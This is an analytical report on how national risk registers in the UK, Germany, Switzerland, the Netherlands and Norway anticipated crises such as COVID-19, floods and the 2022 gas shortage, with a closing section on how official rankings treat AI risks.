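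The Salisbury poisoning is the best example of a crisis the Cabinet Office anticipated. In September 2017 it described small releases of chemicals, including for assassination, and cited the 2006 poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko as a precedent. Six months later, attackers in Salisbury used a nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, another former Russian agent. But the register's entry was mainly about terrorists, while the UK government blamed the Russian state for the attack.

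The likelihood bands are harder to check. In 2015 officials put seven hazards, including heatwaves, storms, severe space weather and pandemic influenza, in the band from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 over five years. The expected number of events would be about 0.35 if all seven were at the bottom of the band and 3.5 if all were at the top, so almost any outcome would fit. The 2017 register's entries on floods, wildfires and power failure also list consequences without numbers, so readers cannot tell how bad a flood has to be to count.

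The government seems to act more on emergencies that recur. It committed £2.5 billion to flood defences in England between 2015 and 2021, meant to protect more than 300,000 homes. Foot and mouth disease cost the UK about £8 billion in 2001 and £15 million in 2007. The Cabinet Office credits the drop to better response arrangements, though some of it was luck, since the second outbreak reached far fewer farms. In both cases the spending followed damage that voters and ministers could remember. Pandemic influenza had ranked higher than floods for years without getting the same attention.

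### The register since COVID-19

In 2022 officials changed the confidential assessment to include a more general pandemic scenario that was not limited to influenza. They kept the smaller scenario for emerging diseases, with up to 2,000 cases, a quarter of them fatal. They again assumed that tracing would end the outbreak, this time with up to 200,000 contacts to follow (Department of Health and Social Care, 2024). But they now listed the conditions for this to work, including that people show symptoms before or as soon as they become infectious, which was not true of COVID-19. They also wrote that if containment fails, the outbreak becomes an epidemic or a pandemic, which has its own entry. This fills the gap between the two old scenarios.

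Officials also went back to judging accidents and natural hazards over five years instead of two, which removed the artificial drop in the pandemic score. The Academy's findings fed into the 2023 register, according to *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023) from the University of Sheffield, whose researcher led the review. The chronic risks analysis followed in July 2025. Before that, officials had struggled to fit continuous harms such as organised crime into a list of discrete events.

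The government has been slower to respond to other criticisms. Hallett found new guidance on vulnerable groups in the 2022 assessment but apparently nothing on how risks interact. In July 2024 the government set up a single ministerial committee on resilience, and by June 2025 it had closed her recommendation for simpler leadership (UK government, 2025). In *Academy comments on government response to COVID Inquiry Module*, the Academy welcomed the progress on its 13 recommendations. A committee and better guidance are easier to deliver than a testing system that can expand quickly, and only another outbreak or a demanding exercise will show whether the UK has such a system.

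The July 2026 register ranks a pandemic and a water supply failure as the two most severe risks, according to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026). The pandemic entry now covers "disease X", meaning a pathogen nobody has identified yet. Defence Online (2026) reports that the government added seven risks, including election interference and cyberattacks on water and police systems. The CrowdStrike outage prompted another addition, "digital resilience failure", two years later.

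The revision of the entry on a national power cut is more encouraging. The UK has never had one, and officials used the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal to work out how a failure might spread to water, transport and communications. They had earlier studied South Korea's MERS outbreak for similar lessons, but their draft also assumed an outbreak of the same size. The final version allowed for ten times as many cases.

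## Risk registers in Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Norway

The UK's 2019 assessment allowed for 200 deaths from a new infectious disease. In 2013, German officials had published a scenario in which a hypothetical coronavirus kills 7.5 million people. If identifying the right danger were enough to prepare a country for it, Germany should have been far better prepared for COVID-19 than the UK.

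### What the four governments publish

German officials pick one or two dangers a year and describe each at length for parliament, rather than publishing a long list like the UK's. The federal government's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2012* (2013) covers a flood and a pandemic. Officials place each scenario in one of five likelihood classes, from at least once in 10 years to less than once in 10,000 years, and grade 16 kinds of damage from A to E.

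These frequencies are no more precise than the UK's bands, although they look it. One German class runs from once in 100 years to once in 1,000, a tenfold range, while the UK's band of 5–25% over five years is roughly once in 20 years to once in 100, a fivefold range. Germany's top class for deaths starts at 10,000, so an epidemic that kills 11,000 people gets the same grade as one that kills 7.5 million.

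The Swiss assessment is more numerical. The civil protection office, BABS, converts harm to people, the environment, the economy and society into francs (*Faktenblatt Nationale Risikoanalyse Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz 2020*, 2020). It can then rank dangers by expected loss, the damage multiplied by the frequency. Suppose a power shortage would cost 100 billion francs and happens once in 50 years, while a war would cost 1,000 billion and happens once in 1,000 years. The shortage ranks higher because its expected loss is 2 billion francs a year and the war's is 1 billion, although the war would do ten times the damage.

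Brem (2021), who works on the analysis at BABS, ranks the 2020 results by three measures, and a different risk comes first on each. Armed conflict is first by damage, restrictions on shipping by frequency, and an electricity shortage by expected loss. A single published ranking would have shown only one of these as the top risk.

In the Netherlands, a network of research institutes and government agencies called the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid writes the assessment. In 2019 it deliberately rated impact on six national security interests separately from likelihood, but it left out how well the country could cope. The network had examined capabilities for each theme five years earlier (Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid, 2019), so the newer document is less useful to planners looking for gaps. Norway's civil protection directorate publishes detailed crisis scenarios with estimated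 deaths and economic losses, which are closer to the German model than to the UK's short entries.

### The SARS-like pandemic Germany modelled in 2012

Germany's public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, led the work on the pandemic scenario. It devised a hypothetical virus called Modi-SARS, almost identical to the 2003 SARS virus except that people become infectious as soon as symptoms appear, which makes isolating them much less effective.

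The virus passes from wild animals to people through markets in Southeast Asia in February. Ten infected travellers bring it to Germany, including someone staffing a stand at a trade fair and a student returning from a semester in China. Each patient infects three others, and each round of infection takes three days. After ten deaths, the authorities close schools, cancel large events and quarantine contacts, which cuts the number each patient infects to 1.6 for about a year.

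The first wave peaks after 300 days with 6 million people ill at once. More than 4 million of them need a hospital bed, but Germany has 500,000, many already occupied. Without countermeasures, the peak would come after about 170 days with 19 million ill. Immunity lasts about a year and the virus mutates, so two more waves follow before a vaccine becomes available after three years. The three waves cause 29, 23 and 26 million illnesses, 78 million in all. One patient in ten dies, for a total of at least 7.5 million deaths. Officials estimate that such an event occurs once in 100 to 1,000 years.

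| | Scenario | COVID-19 in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| First known case | April | January 2020 |
| Deaths among the ill | 10% | Around 1% or less |
| Vaccine | After three years | After eleven months |
| Deaths in three years | At least 7.5 million | About 165,000 |

The scenario was over forty times deadlier than COVID-19 proved to be, although officials had explicitly said that it was not a forecast. Its account of the consequences was much more accurate. Officials expected shortages of masks and disinfectant, contradictory official advice, a search for someone to blame, and people dropping precautions when cases fell, causing cases to rise again. They also noted that Germany had no guidelines for deciding whom to treat when hospitals were full, and advised settling that before a crisis.

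They did not estimate the economic cost, but said it could be immense. They also recommended analysing several versions of each danger, because another pathogen would behave differently. None of the analyses in the next four years covered pandemics again. Like their British colleagues, German officials had one severe pandemic scenario, which was closer to COVID-19 in kind than the British one but further from it in scale.

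### What officials did with the scenario

The 2012 analysis contained no recommendations. Officials regarded analysis as a technical job and left politicians to decide which risks were acceptable and what to do about them. They began adding recommendations only in 2015, and wrote them for the earlier scenarios afterwards. The later recommendations appeared in the German federal government's *Bericht zur Risikoanalyse im Bevölkerungsschutz 2017*, dated April 2019, eight months before COVID-19 emerged. By then, officials had still not carried out the formal evaluation that was supposed to follow the analysis.

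In 2020 MPs from the Left party asked the German government what had come of the scenario. The table compares the government's answers from that July with the main recommendations.

| Recommendation in the 2019 report | Action the government could point to in July 2020 |
|---|---|
| Prepare pandemic plans in advance | A national plan, first published in 2005 and since revised, but written for influenza |
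| Identify key staff and rehearse losing them for good | None |
| Consider a law obliging essential staff to work | None |
| Consider adding hospital beds | Left to the states; intensive care expanded during the pandemic |
| Review stocks of medicines and protective equipment | None |

The first recommendation was for something that already existed, and the last came from an expert commission's 2011 report, which predates the scenario.

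The clearest result was an April 2017 law that lets the government control food production and distribution in a supply crisis. Officials prepared it using the pandemic scenario and other research. Parliament's interior committee put the analysis on its agenda three times in 2013 and discussed it once.

When asked about protective equipment, the federal government said that health and disaster protection were the states' responsibility, that it did not know what they had done, and that the report had been available to any company that wanted to prepare. The states may have done more than the federal government knew, since they were not required to report to it. When asked whether the health minister, Jens Spahn, had known of the scenario in January 2020, the government said he had had access to it as a member of the parliament that received it. Publishing a warning is less effective than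 making someone responsible for acting on it.

### Swiss rankings before and after COVID-19

A pandemic ranked first among the 12 dangers in the Swiss analysis of 2012. In BABS's *Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz* (2015), which covered 33 dangers, an electricity shortage ranked first. The danger of a pandemic had not necessarily fallen, because the 2012 analysis did not include an electricity shortage.

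The Swiss had put a pandemic at or near the top well before 2020, and so did better than the World Economic Forum's respondents. BABS published the 2020 edition that November, during the second wave, so it is not evidence of foresight. It ranked an electricity shortage first, a pandemic second and a mobile network failure third.

The 2025 edition ranks the same two dangers highest and gives a pandemic a higher likelihood than in 2020, according to a BABS text reposted by save.ch. Some increase is reasonable, because four influenza pandemics in a century suggest a chance of about 4% a year for one of any severity, and adding COVID-19 raises that to nearly 5%. A much larger increase would suggest that the recent memory of COVID-19 had swayed the estimate.

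### The floods of July 2021

In the flood scenario of the 2012 German analysis, melting snow and heavy rain in late winter swell the Rhine, the Elbe, the Danube and other large rivers for two months. On many stretches, the water rises above the level expected once in 200 years. Officials assumed that warnings would come early enough for large evacuations. They chose snowmelt because such floods were common in the past and affect most of the country's river basins.

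In July 2021 extreme rain fell on small, steep valleys in western Germany. More than 180 people died, most of them along the Ahr, a tributary of the Rhine, and the damage exceeded €30 billion. Forecasters had warned of the rain days ahead. The assumption that people would have time to leave failed because the district did not order an evacuation until about 11 p.m., after the river had flooded villages upstream.

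Officials wrote that a summer flood might give different results from their scenario. One struck the Elbe and the Danube in June 2013, five months after the report came out, but the scenarios they analysed over the next three years were a winter storm, a storm surge, a nuclear accident and a chemical release. The Ahr had already had deadly summer floods in 1804 and 1910. A flood scenario chosen for its national importance will tend to feature large rivers, so people in a small valley could have read this one without learning much about their own danger.

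The Dutch had also prepared for a different flood from the one that came in 2021. Their 2014 assessment included a breach in a dike on the Lek, a branch of the Rhine, in the low-lying west. *Nationaal Veiligheidsprofiel 2016*, published by the public health institute RIVM, treated flooding, extreme weather and drought as separate natural disasters. In 2021 the Meuse and its tributaries flooded in the hilly south. Tens of thousands of people left their homes and nobody drowned. The Dutch had widened and deepened the Meuse after floods in 1993 and 1995, which probably protected the people along it more than any scenario did. The flooding was also less violent than in the Ahr valley.

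### The loss of Russian gas in 2022

Germany bought more than half of its gas from Russia in 2021. None of its six risk analyses from 2012 to 2016 concerned a gas cut-off. In the 2019 report, officials noticed that they had never examined the supply of heat, and suggested that a 2018 national crisis exercise simulating a gas shortage might help fill that gap. The government had therefore rehearsed a gas shortage without publishing an estimate of its likelihood or severity.

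The exercise did little to reduce the dependence. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas, and storage sites controlled by Russia's Gazprom were nearly empty. The government then quickly required companies to fill storage, opened a floating import terminal in December, and set aside up to €200 billion to shield households and firms from high prices. Industry cut its use, the winter was mild, and Germany never had to ration gas.

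Switzerland had ranked the related danger of an electricity shortage first since 2015. BABS's *Strommangellage* (2020) defines such a shortage as one that lasts days, weeks or months and that the economy cannot overcome by itself. It gives the example of a period when rivers and reservoirs are low and imports cannot make up the difference. In 2022 scarce gas and the closure of many French nuclear reactors made imports doubtful. The Swiss government paid hydropower companies to hold back water for the end of winter and installed emergency generators, and no shortage occurred.

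That winter neither confirms the ranking nor shows it was a false alarm. BABS had identified the weakness, reliance on winter imports, but the government took these particular precautions only when a shortage looked imminent, seven years after the danger reached first place. Germany, which had not published an analysis of its gas problem, reacted at about the same time.

### Reviews of the methods

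*How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment?* (Vlek, 2013) evaluated the two countries' methods using decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. A register gives the likelihood and impact of a flood, but a minister with €1 billion to spend needs to compare options, such as how much harm a dike would prevent and how much a stock of masks would. The largest risk may be one that money can hardly reduce. The Dutch method also combined ten kinds of impact into one score, so the ranking depended partly on the weight given to each.

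Boyd and Wilson (2023), in *Assumptions, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic/Existential Risk*, varied the assumptions behind a national risk assessment for a sample set of dangers. Changing the time horizon, the choice of scenario, the decision rule or the discount rate (how much less a future harm counts than a present one) changed how large the risks appeared, and so could change their ranking. They also found that most national assessments omit the very largest dangers, such as those that could end civilisation. These dangers were too large to justify leaving out, even when they counted only people alive today and discounted future harm heavily. The probabilities they needed are very uncertain, but omitting a danger in effect sets its probability at zero.

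*National Risk Assessments* (2018), a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares how 20 members make and use their assessments. It is a useful guide to procedures, such as which ministry leads and who sees the results. It does not check the assessments against later events, so a country could follow all the good practice the report describes and still misjudge its risks.

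### Did the right scenario help?

Norway's coronavirus commission concluded in 2021 that the authorities had known a pandemic was the most likely national crisis and would do the most harm, but were still unprepared and lacked, for instance, protective equipment. Yet Norway had one of the lowest death rates in Europe. It closed schools and restricted travel early, and its population is fairly spread out and has high trust in government.

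Germany had far fewer deaths per head than the UK in the first wave, but this may owe more to early testing than to its better scenario. German laboratories developed a test in January 2020, and many could run it within weeks. The scenario contained no plan for mass testing, and officials had only assumed that laboratories would keep working.

The 2019 *Global Health Security Index* scored 195 countries out of 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, two American organisations, built it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The average score was 40. The United States ranked first with 83.5, followed by the UK in 2nd place, the Netherlands in 3rd, Switzerland in 13th, Germany in 14th and Norway in 16th. Of these six countries, Norway ranked lowest but had the fewest COVID-19 deaths per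 head, while the United States and the UK did badly.

Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared the index with how OECD countries handled the first months of the pandemic and found that it did not predict their performance. A much larger study in *The Lancet*, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower in countries where people had more trust in government and in each other.

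By contrast, Ledesma and colleagues (2023) found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality, with the United States a clear exception. They made two corrections, using estimates of excess deaths instead of recorded deaths and adjusting for age. Poor countries miss many deaths, so a low-scoring country that records one death in five appears to have a fifth of its true mortality. Rich countries have older populations, in which the same virus kills more people. Some of the researchers had helped to build the index, and excess deaths are modelled where records are poor. But both corrections are sensible, and the early studies that relied on recorded deaths were biased against the index.

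Even a perfect index would not show whether a scenario helps, because it measures laboratories, laws and hospitals rather than what officials had written in a register. A fair test would list the purchases and plans that followed from a scenario and check whether anyone used them when the crisis came. For Germany, that list contains only the 2017 food law, which the government did not need for rationing in 2020.

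Local comparisons could show more. Germany's federal civil protection agency adapted its method for rural districts and cities in 2015, and some have used it. Researchers could compare districts that had analysed flash floods before July 2021 with similar ones that had not, matching them by rainfall and terrain, and see which ordered evacuations sooner. The same design would work for hospitals and mask stocks in 2020. These studies would need the districts' own records, which districts do not have to send to the federal government.

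## Errors that recur across the cases, and why

| Crisis | Review before it | Danger listed | Rated likelihood | Severity estimate | Action beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Bank of England, April 2007 | Yes | High | Too low | Little |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | IMF, April 2007 | Partly | Low | Too low | Little |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | World Economic Forum, January 2007 | Yes | High | About right | None known |
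| Swine flu, 2009 | UK register, 2008 | Yes | High | Too high | Some |
| Rush for cash, March 2020 | Federal Reserve, November 2019 | Partly | None given | Too low | None known |
| COVID-19 | World Economic Forum, January 2020 | Yes | Low | Too low | None known |
| COVID-19 | UK confidential assessment, 2019 | Partly | Medium | Too low | Some |
| COVID-19 | German pandemic scenario, 2012 | Yes | Medium | Too high | Little |
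| Invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | World Economic Forum, January 2022 | Yes | None given | Too low | None known |
| Loss of Russian gas, 2022 | German risk analyses, 2012–16 | No | None given | None given | Little |
| Gilt crisis, September 2022 | Bank of England, November 2018 | Yes | Low | Too low | Little |
| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | Federal Reserve, November 2022 | Partly | Low | Too low | Little |
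| War on Iran, 2026 | World Economic Forum, January 2026 | Partly | High | Too early to tell | None known |

A danger counts as listed if a reader could have recognised the event from the entry, and as partly listed if reviewers named only part of it or a closely related danger. The likelihood column records how likely they rated the danger, mostly relative to other dangers, because one event cannot prove a probability wrong. The severity column compares the harm they described with the harm that followed. The last column covers relevant steps that anyone took before the crisis.

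These grades are judgements in hindsight, and several could fairly be different. City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry* reports that Hallett called the absence of a pandemic-scale coronavirus from the UK assessments a "fundamental error", which would change "partly" to "no". A defender of the register would say "yes", since a pandemic had been among its highest risks for over a decade. Staff at the IMF (2011) might also claim a "yes", since they told their evaluators that they had cited many of the vulnerabilities but misjudged how much these mattered. A critic could object to the two "too high" grades because officials were describing a worst case, which a milder event does not refute. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024), Hallett shares an earlier reviewer's concern that people mistake such scenarios for predictions.

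The sample is also lopsided. Two crises fill six of the thirteen rows, and the table has no false alarms because it includes only dangers that happened. Selecting only crises exaggerates the severity errors in particular, because an event that turns out milder than officials feared is seldom called a crisis.

### Patterns and exceptions

Reviewers had listed the danger at least partly in twelve of the thirteen rows. This is a modest achievement, because their lists were long and their labels broad. The exception is the loss of Germany's gas supply, which officials had rehearsed but never analysed in a published report.

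The most consistent error is in severity, which reviewers set too low in eight of the eleven rows that can be graded. The errors seem to depend on which past event reviewers started from. British planners used the 1918 influenza as their model and overestimated the severity of swine flu. German planners started from SARS but deliberately assumed a virus that was harder to contain, and they also overestimated severity. Most of the underestimates started from a milder past event. For example, the Bank of England's severe case for household debt resembled the recession of the early 1990s. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that an expert committee had told the health department in 2013 that an outbreak of a new disease was "probable" but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact beyond that. The department then based its scenarios for 2014 and 2016 on a single outbreak, SARS, which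 health workers had contained.

The likelihood column has no clear pattern, with four high ratings, four low, two medium and three missing.

Reviewers usually rated dangers one at a time, but the crises combined them. The Bank of England estimated the cost of six vulnerabilities separately, and the Federal Reserve discussed bond losses and depositors likely to withdraw their money in different chapters. This error can be large. The engineer Jim Hall told the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee that 15% of British homes are at risk of flooding, but 60% depend on infrastructure that is at risk. An official who counts only the homes at risk of flooding misses three-quarters of the households that a flood could affect. The main exceptions are the German pandemic scenario and the World Economic Forum's 2007 pandemic story. Both sets of authors had to describe a crisis from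 beginning to end, which makes it hard to overlook effects such as sick people missing work.

The Forum's respondents, the New York Fed's contacts and the compilers of the UK register also tended to rank dangers higher after they had struck. The table omits this pattern because a single edition cannot show it. The Forum's warning about house prices in 2007 and the return of trade to the New York Fed's list in autumn 2024 were exceptions, since both came before the danger struck.

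### What goes wrong on a risk matrix

The UK register, like many companies' risk lists, uses a risk matrix, a grid that sorts dangers by likelihood band and impact band. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that ranking dangers by cell can put them in the wrong order, though readers naturally start with those in the top corner.

In the simplest grid, probability and loss each have two bands, divided at 0.5. Loss runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst loss on the scale. Risk A has a probability of 0.45 and a loss of 0.9, while risk B has 0.55 for both. B goes in the top cell because it is above both cut-offs, and A goes in a middle cell because its probability is just below 0.5. But the expected loss, probability times loss, is 0.41 for A and 0.30 for B, so anyone who follows the grid deals with the smaller risk first.

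*Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late blog, 2009) explains that a grid's ranking can be trusted only if, at a minimum, every risk in the top category has a larger expected loss than every risk in the bottom one. The two-by-two grid meets this requirement, because risks in the top cell have an expected loss of at least 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) and risks in the bottom cell have less. But a risk in a middle cell can have an expected loss of anything from 0 to 0.5, so it may be bigger than a top risk or smaller than a bottom one.

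The problem gets worse when severe dangers are rare and mild ones are common, as is roughly the case with pandemics and floods. Suppose that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. A danger with a severity of 0.6 then has a frequency of 0.15 and an expected loss of 0.09, and the matrix puts it in a middle cell. A danger with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a higher expected loss of 0.14, but the matrix puts it in the bottom cell. The matrix misorders every pair of dangers split between these two cells, so ranking them at random would be more accurate. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in this situation.

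Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested this on real data on the risk of catching twelve infections from blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity were negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, and the "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of a thousand. But the matrix never put a smaller risk in a higher category than a larger one. To produce such a reversal, the researchers had to invent data points that fitted the same trend. They concluded that officials should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them. Twelve infections are a small sample, and the severity scores were the researchers' own judgement, but the result suggests that reversals are less common in practice than in theory.

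Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists 24 faults and proposes replacing matrices with full calculations. That works for floods, which have long records. But the House of Lords committee pointed out that the likelihood of a terrorist attack may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and multiplying such a guess by an estimate of the damage gives a number that looks more reliable than it is.

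Averaging scores across different kinds of harm is a fault that would be easy to fix. John Beddington, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the committee that such averaging was not meaningful. An emergency that scores 5 for deaths and 1 on four other measures averages 1.8, so it ranks below one that scores 2 on all five.

Bad grids, however, explain only a small part of the errors in the table. Central banks and the IMF, which did not use a grid to rank dangers, made five of the ten severity errors. The UK's entry for new diseases assumed 200 deaths, and a better way of combining likelihood and impact would not have corrected that assumption.

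### Pressures on the people who write the reviews

Recent events weigh too heavily in people's judgement. In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people estimate how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. This would explain why infectious diseases rose in the Forum's ranking after Ebola and COVID-19 and fell in between. Some movement is reasonable, because each outbreak is evidence of how often outbreaks happen, but one more pandemic in a century barely changes the historical rate.

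Reviews also give too much weight to the recent past when they rely on short data series. The Bank of England did this when it based its severe case for bank defaults on a few years of prices. Reasoning from a longer record helps, as when UK officials rightly kept pandemics at the top of the risk register after swine flu proved mild.

Authorities also worry that a warning will cause the panic it describes. The danger is real. Queues formed outside Northern Rock after the BBC reported that the bank had asked for emergency support. Londono and colleagues list this fear among the reasons a central bank may say less than it knows. Their reasoning implies that officials hold back bad news and publish good news, so readers can't take the absence of a warning as reassurance. Direct evidence is scarce, since officials rarely record that they kept quiet. The closest example here is the IMF's alarming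 estimate of March 2008, which it did not publish, though its reasons are unclear.

Officials have good reason to stay silent during a bank run, when speaking could cause panic. That reason is weak three years earlier, when banks still have time to raise capital, and it doesn't justify hiding estimates of flood damage. But the House of Lords committee found secrecy throughout the UK assessment, including for natural hazards. Some of the scientific agencies that were supposed to check the assessment lacked the security clearance to read all of it.

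The third pressure is that official bodies rarely contradict their own policies, or those of the governments that own them. Staff told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that they had geared analysis to "justify" what national authorities proposed. In a separate survey, most respondents said their research had to be aligned with the IMF's views. The evaluators also found that IMF teams were more comfortable giving harsh assessments to smaller countries. Staff had much the same training wherever they worked, so this difference is more likely to come from the countries' power than from honest agreement.

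Governments have the same difficulty with their own decisions. Gus O'Donnell, formerly the UK's most senior civil servant, told the House of Lords committee that officials did not properly assess the consequences of major political decisions. The government's own package of tax cuts triggered the gilt crisis of September 2022, and civil servants would probably not list a coming budget in the national risk register. Scientific advisers had a milder version of the problem before COVID-19. According to The Independent, Hallett found that they lacked the freedom to express dissenting views and that "groupthink" often weakened their advice.

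### From warning to action

Most research on why warnings go unheeded concerns wars and mass killings. *Warning Without Response*, from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, blames limited political will, institutional inertia and fragmented accountability. It adds that warning systems often start working too late, when a crisis is already imminent.

Christoph Meyer, a professor at King's College London, doubted that good warnings had been as common as this explanation assumes. His alternative explanation was that researchers exaggerate the quality of warnings and underestimate how hard it is for decision-makers to know whom to believe (King's College London, *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*). His team spent three years studying conflicts including Kosovo, Darfur and Georgia, and interviewed officials who had been responsible for responding. They concluded that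 the Rwandan genocide could not have been prevented, because valid warnings emerged only once the conflict was escalating, according to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva (2011).

That conclusion is open to dispute. In January 1994, three months before the genocide, the UN commander in Rwanda, Roméo Dallaire, cabled headquarters that an informant had described hidden weapons and preparations to kill Tutsi. Headquarters refused him permission to seize the weapons. But officials at headquarters had one informant's word, among many other alarming reports, so the case also illustrates Meyer's point about belief.

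Each explanation fits some of the cases in the table. The Bank of England called the risk "limited" before the gilt crisis, and the Federal Reserve had not brought its evidence together before Silicon Valley Bank failed. Those warnings were weak, and a better rating might have made a difference. The UK's pandemic entry was already at the top of the list, so a better ranking could not have drawn more attention to it.

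David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman, who study how people communicate risk, told a House of Lords committee that governments have no incentive to prepare for a disaster that will probably not come in their term. A disaster with a 1% chance each year has about a 5% chance of striking during a five-year parliament. About nineteen governments in twenty could therefore spend nothing on preparing and never face the disaster, while one that did prepare might be accused of waste. The committee cited research putting the average benefit of reducing disaster risk at about four times the cost, but much of that benefit goes to later governments. Oliver Letwin, a former minister responsible for resilience, doubted that even a dedicated minister could get money from the Treasury for something that was not happening.

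After the UK's 2016 influenza exercise, officials recommended a single plan setting out what each organisation would do in a pandemic. The committee concluded that the government had apparently not put it into effect by 2020. Karen Reddin, who took part in the exercise, blamed a "lack of will" while ministers were occupied with Brexit. The government's 2018 strategy on biological threats devoted one of its 48 pages to implementation. The committee wanted an independent office to audit preparations and report on the gaps, which would at least increase the pressure to act.

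### Crises that never happened

Defenders of official reviews can object that these cases undercount the reviews' successes, because inquiries examine banks that failed and a table of crises omits those that officials prevented.

Some averted disasters do leave evidence. On 5 December 2013 a storm pushed the North Sea up England's east coast to levels that in places exceeded those of 1953, when flooding killed 307 people in England. This time about 2,800 properties flooded and nobody drowned. Engineers had built higher sea walls and the Thames Barrier, and forecasters gave enough notice for thousands of people to leave. Coastal flooding was then among the highest risks on the UK register. But the register was only five years old, and most of the protection dated from the decades after 1953, so the memory of that flood deserves more of the credit than the ranking.

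Part of the spillway at Toddbrook Reservoir in Derbyshire, one of the House of Lords committee's case studies, collapsed after heavy rain in 2019. Police evacuated about 1,500 people from the town below, and crews pumped water out until the dam was safe. The emergency response worked well, but better maintenance might have made it unnecessary.

In finance, the evidence is statistical. Londono and colleagues found a link between gloomier reports, tighter rules and fewer downturns in lending. That is consistent with prevention, but it doesn't show that any particular crisis was averted.

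The 2013 flood is easier to count as a success because tide gauges measured the water separately from the damage, showing that a similar shock did far less harm. Bank runs have no equivalent gauge, but a central bank could come closer by publishing, with each warning, the size of the shock it had in mind and the measures it wanted. Readers could then check whether the shock arrived and whether those measures were in place. Counting such successes would improve the "action" column but would not change the severity grades, which cover only crises that happened.

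## Where official rankings place AI risks, and the incidents of 2026

Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey for 2026 ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 8th out of 33 risks for the current year, 30th over two years and 5th over ten. In the 2025 edition, it ranked 31st over two years and 6th over ten.

The ranks for the current year and the next two years seem to contradict each other, because the next two years include 2026. This is partly because the current-year list counts votes, while the two-year list averages severity scores. The 4% who picked AI for 2026, about 50 people, were enough for 8th place. But if 5% of respondents gave AI a 7 out of 7 on the two-year list and the rest gave it a 3, the average would be 3.2, and nobody could tell from the rank that a minority was extremely worried. Respondents may also have thought trouble with AI was likely in 2026 but would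 not do much harm, and the published ranks are consistent with both explanations.

The World Economic Forum suggests the two-year rank may also be low because respondents see the risks as still fairly distant, or count them as part of other dangers, such as misinformation, which ranked 2nd. Cyber insecurity ranked 6th. The Forum describes the two-year outlook for technological risks as relatively positive, with 32% of respondents expecting a calm or stable period.

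### Rankings, descriptions and a few probabilities

The UK government covers AI risks in several documents. Its chronic risks analysis has 26 entries, which are grouped by theme and not ranked. One covers the impacts of AI's use and capability, next to entries on cyber threats and the dominance of global technology companies.

The National Risk Register does give likelihoods and impacts, but it covers AI mainly as a tool for attackers. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) links the cyberattack entries added in July 2026 to the rapid spread of more sophisticated AI. Some of the new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

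None of the six "spotlight risks" in the guide to the register is about AI. Eight days before it came out, the foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, had called AI the greatest security challenge of the next decade, as reported in The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026). The two positions are compatible because the register looks at most five years ahead. Together they match the views of the Forum's respondents, who ranked AI low in the near term and high in the long term.

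In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 register already treated AI as a chronic risk and that loss-of-control scenarios belonged in a separate AI risk register kept by another department (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The government had therefore considered the danger, but emergency planners would not have found it in the National Risk Register.

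Two international reports also cover AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the UK's AI Security Institute publishes with the support of more than 30 countries, reviews the research on general-purpose AI and does not rank the risks. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* highlights deepfakes, biological weapons and cyberattacks as growing concerns. The safety report also discusses loss of control, but gives no probability for it because experts disagree so much. The United Nations' first *Global Risk Report*, from 2025, lists AI among its risks and, like the Forum's report, is based on a survey. Respondents also judged how prepared the world's institutions were for each danger, which the Forum's severity ranking leaves out.

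When central banks discuss AI risk, they usually mean that shares in AI companies may be overpriced and that the companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, as the Bank of England warned in December 2025. In the New York Fed's autumn 2026 survey, 87% of market contacts named AI, the largest AI figure in any of these reviews. But those contacts could have meant a crash in AI shares, mass layoffs or AI-assisted hacking.

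Official bodies rarely give probabilities for AI risks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises UK organisations on defending their computers, came close in May 2025, when it judged fully automated, advanced cyberattacks "unlikely" up to 2027. On the scale that UK intelligence analysts use, that means a roughly 25–35% chance. In late 2026 the NCSC's chief warned, without giving a probability, that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC's *Cyber chief*).

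### Why "adverse outcomes of AI" can hardly turn out wrong

The Forum defines its AI entry as the negative consequences of advances in AI, intended or not, for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. This definition covers a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match, a wave of layoffs and the end of civilisation, and events that fit it happen every week.

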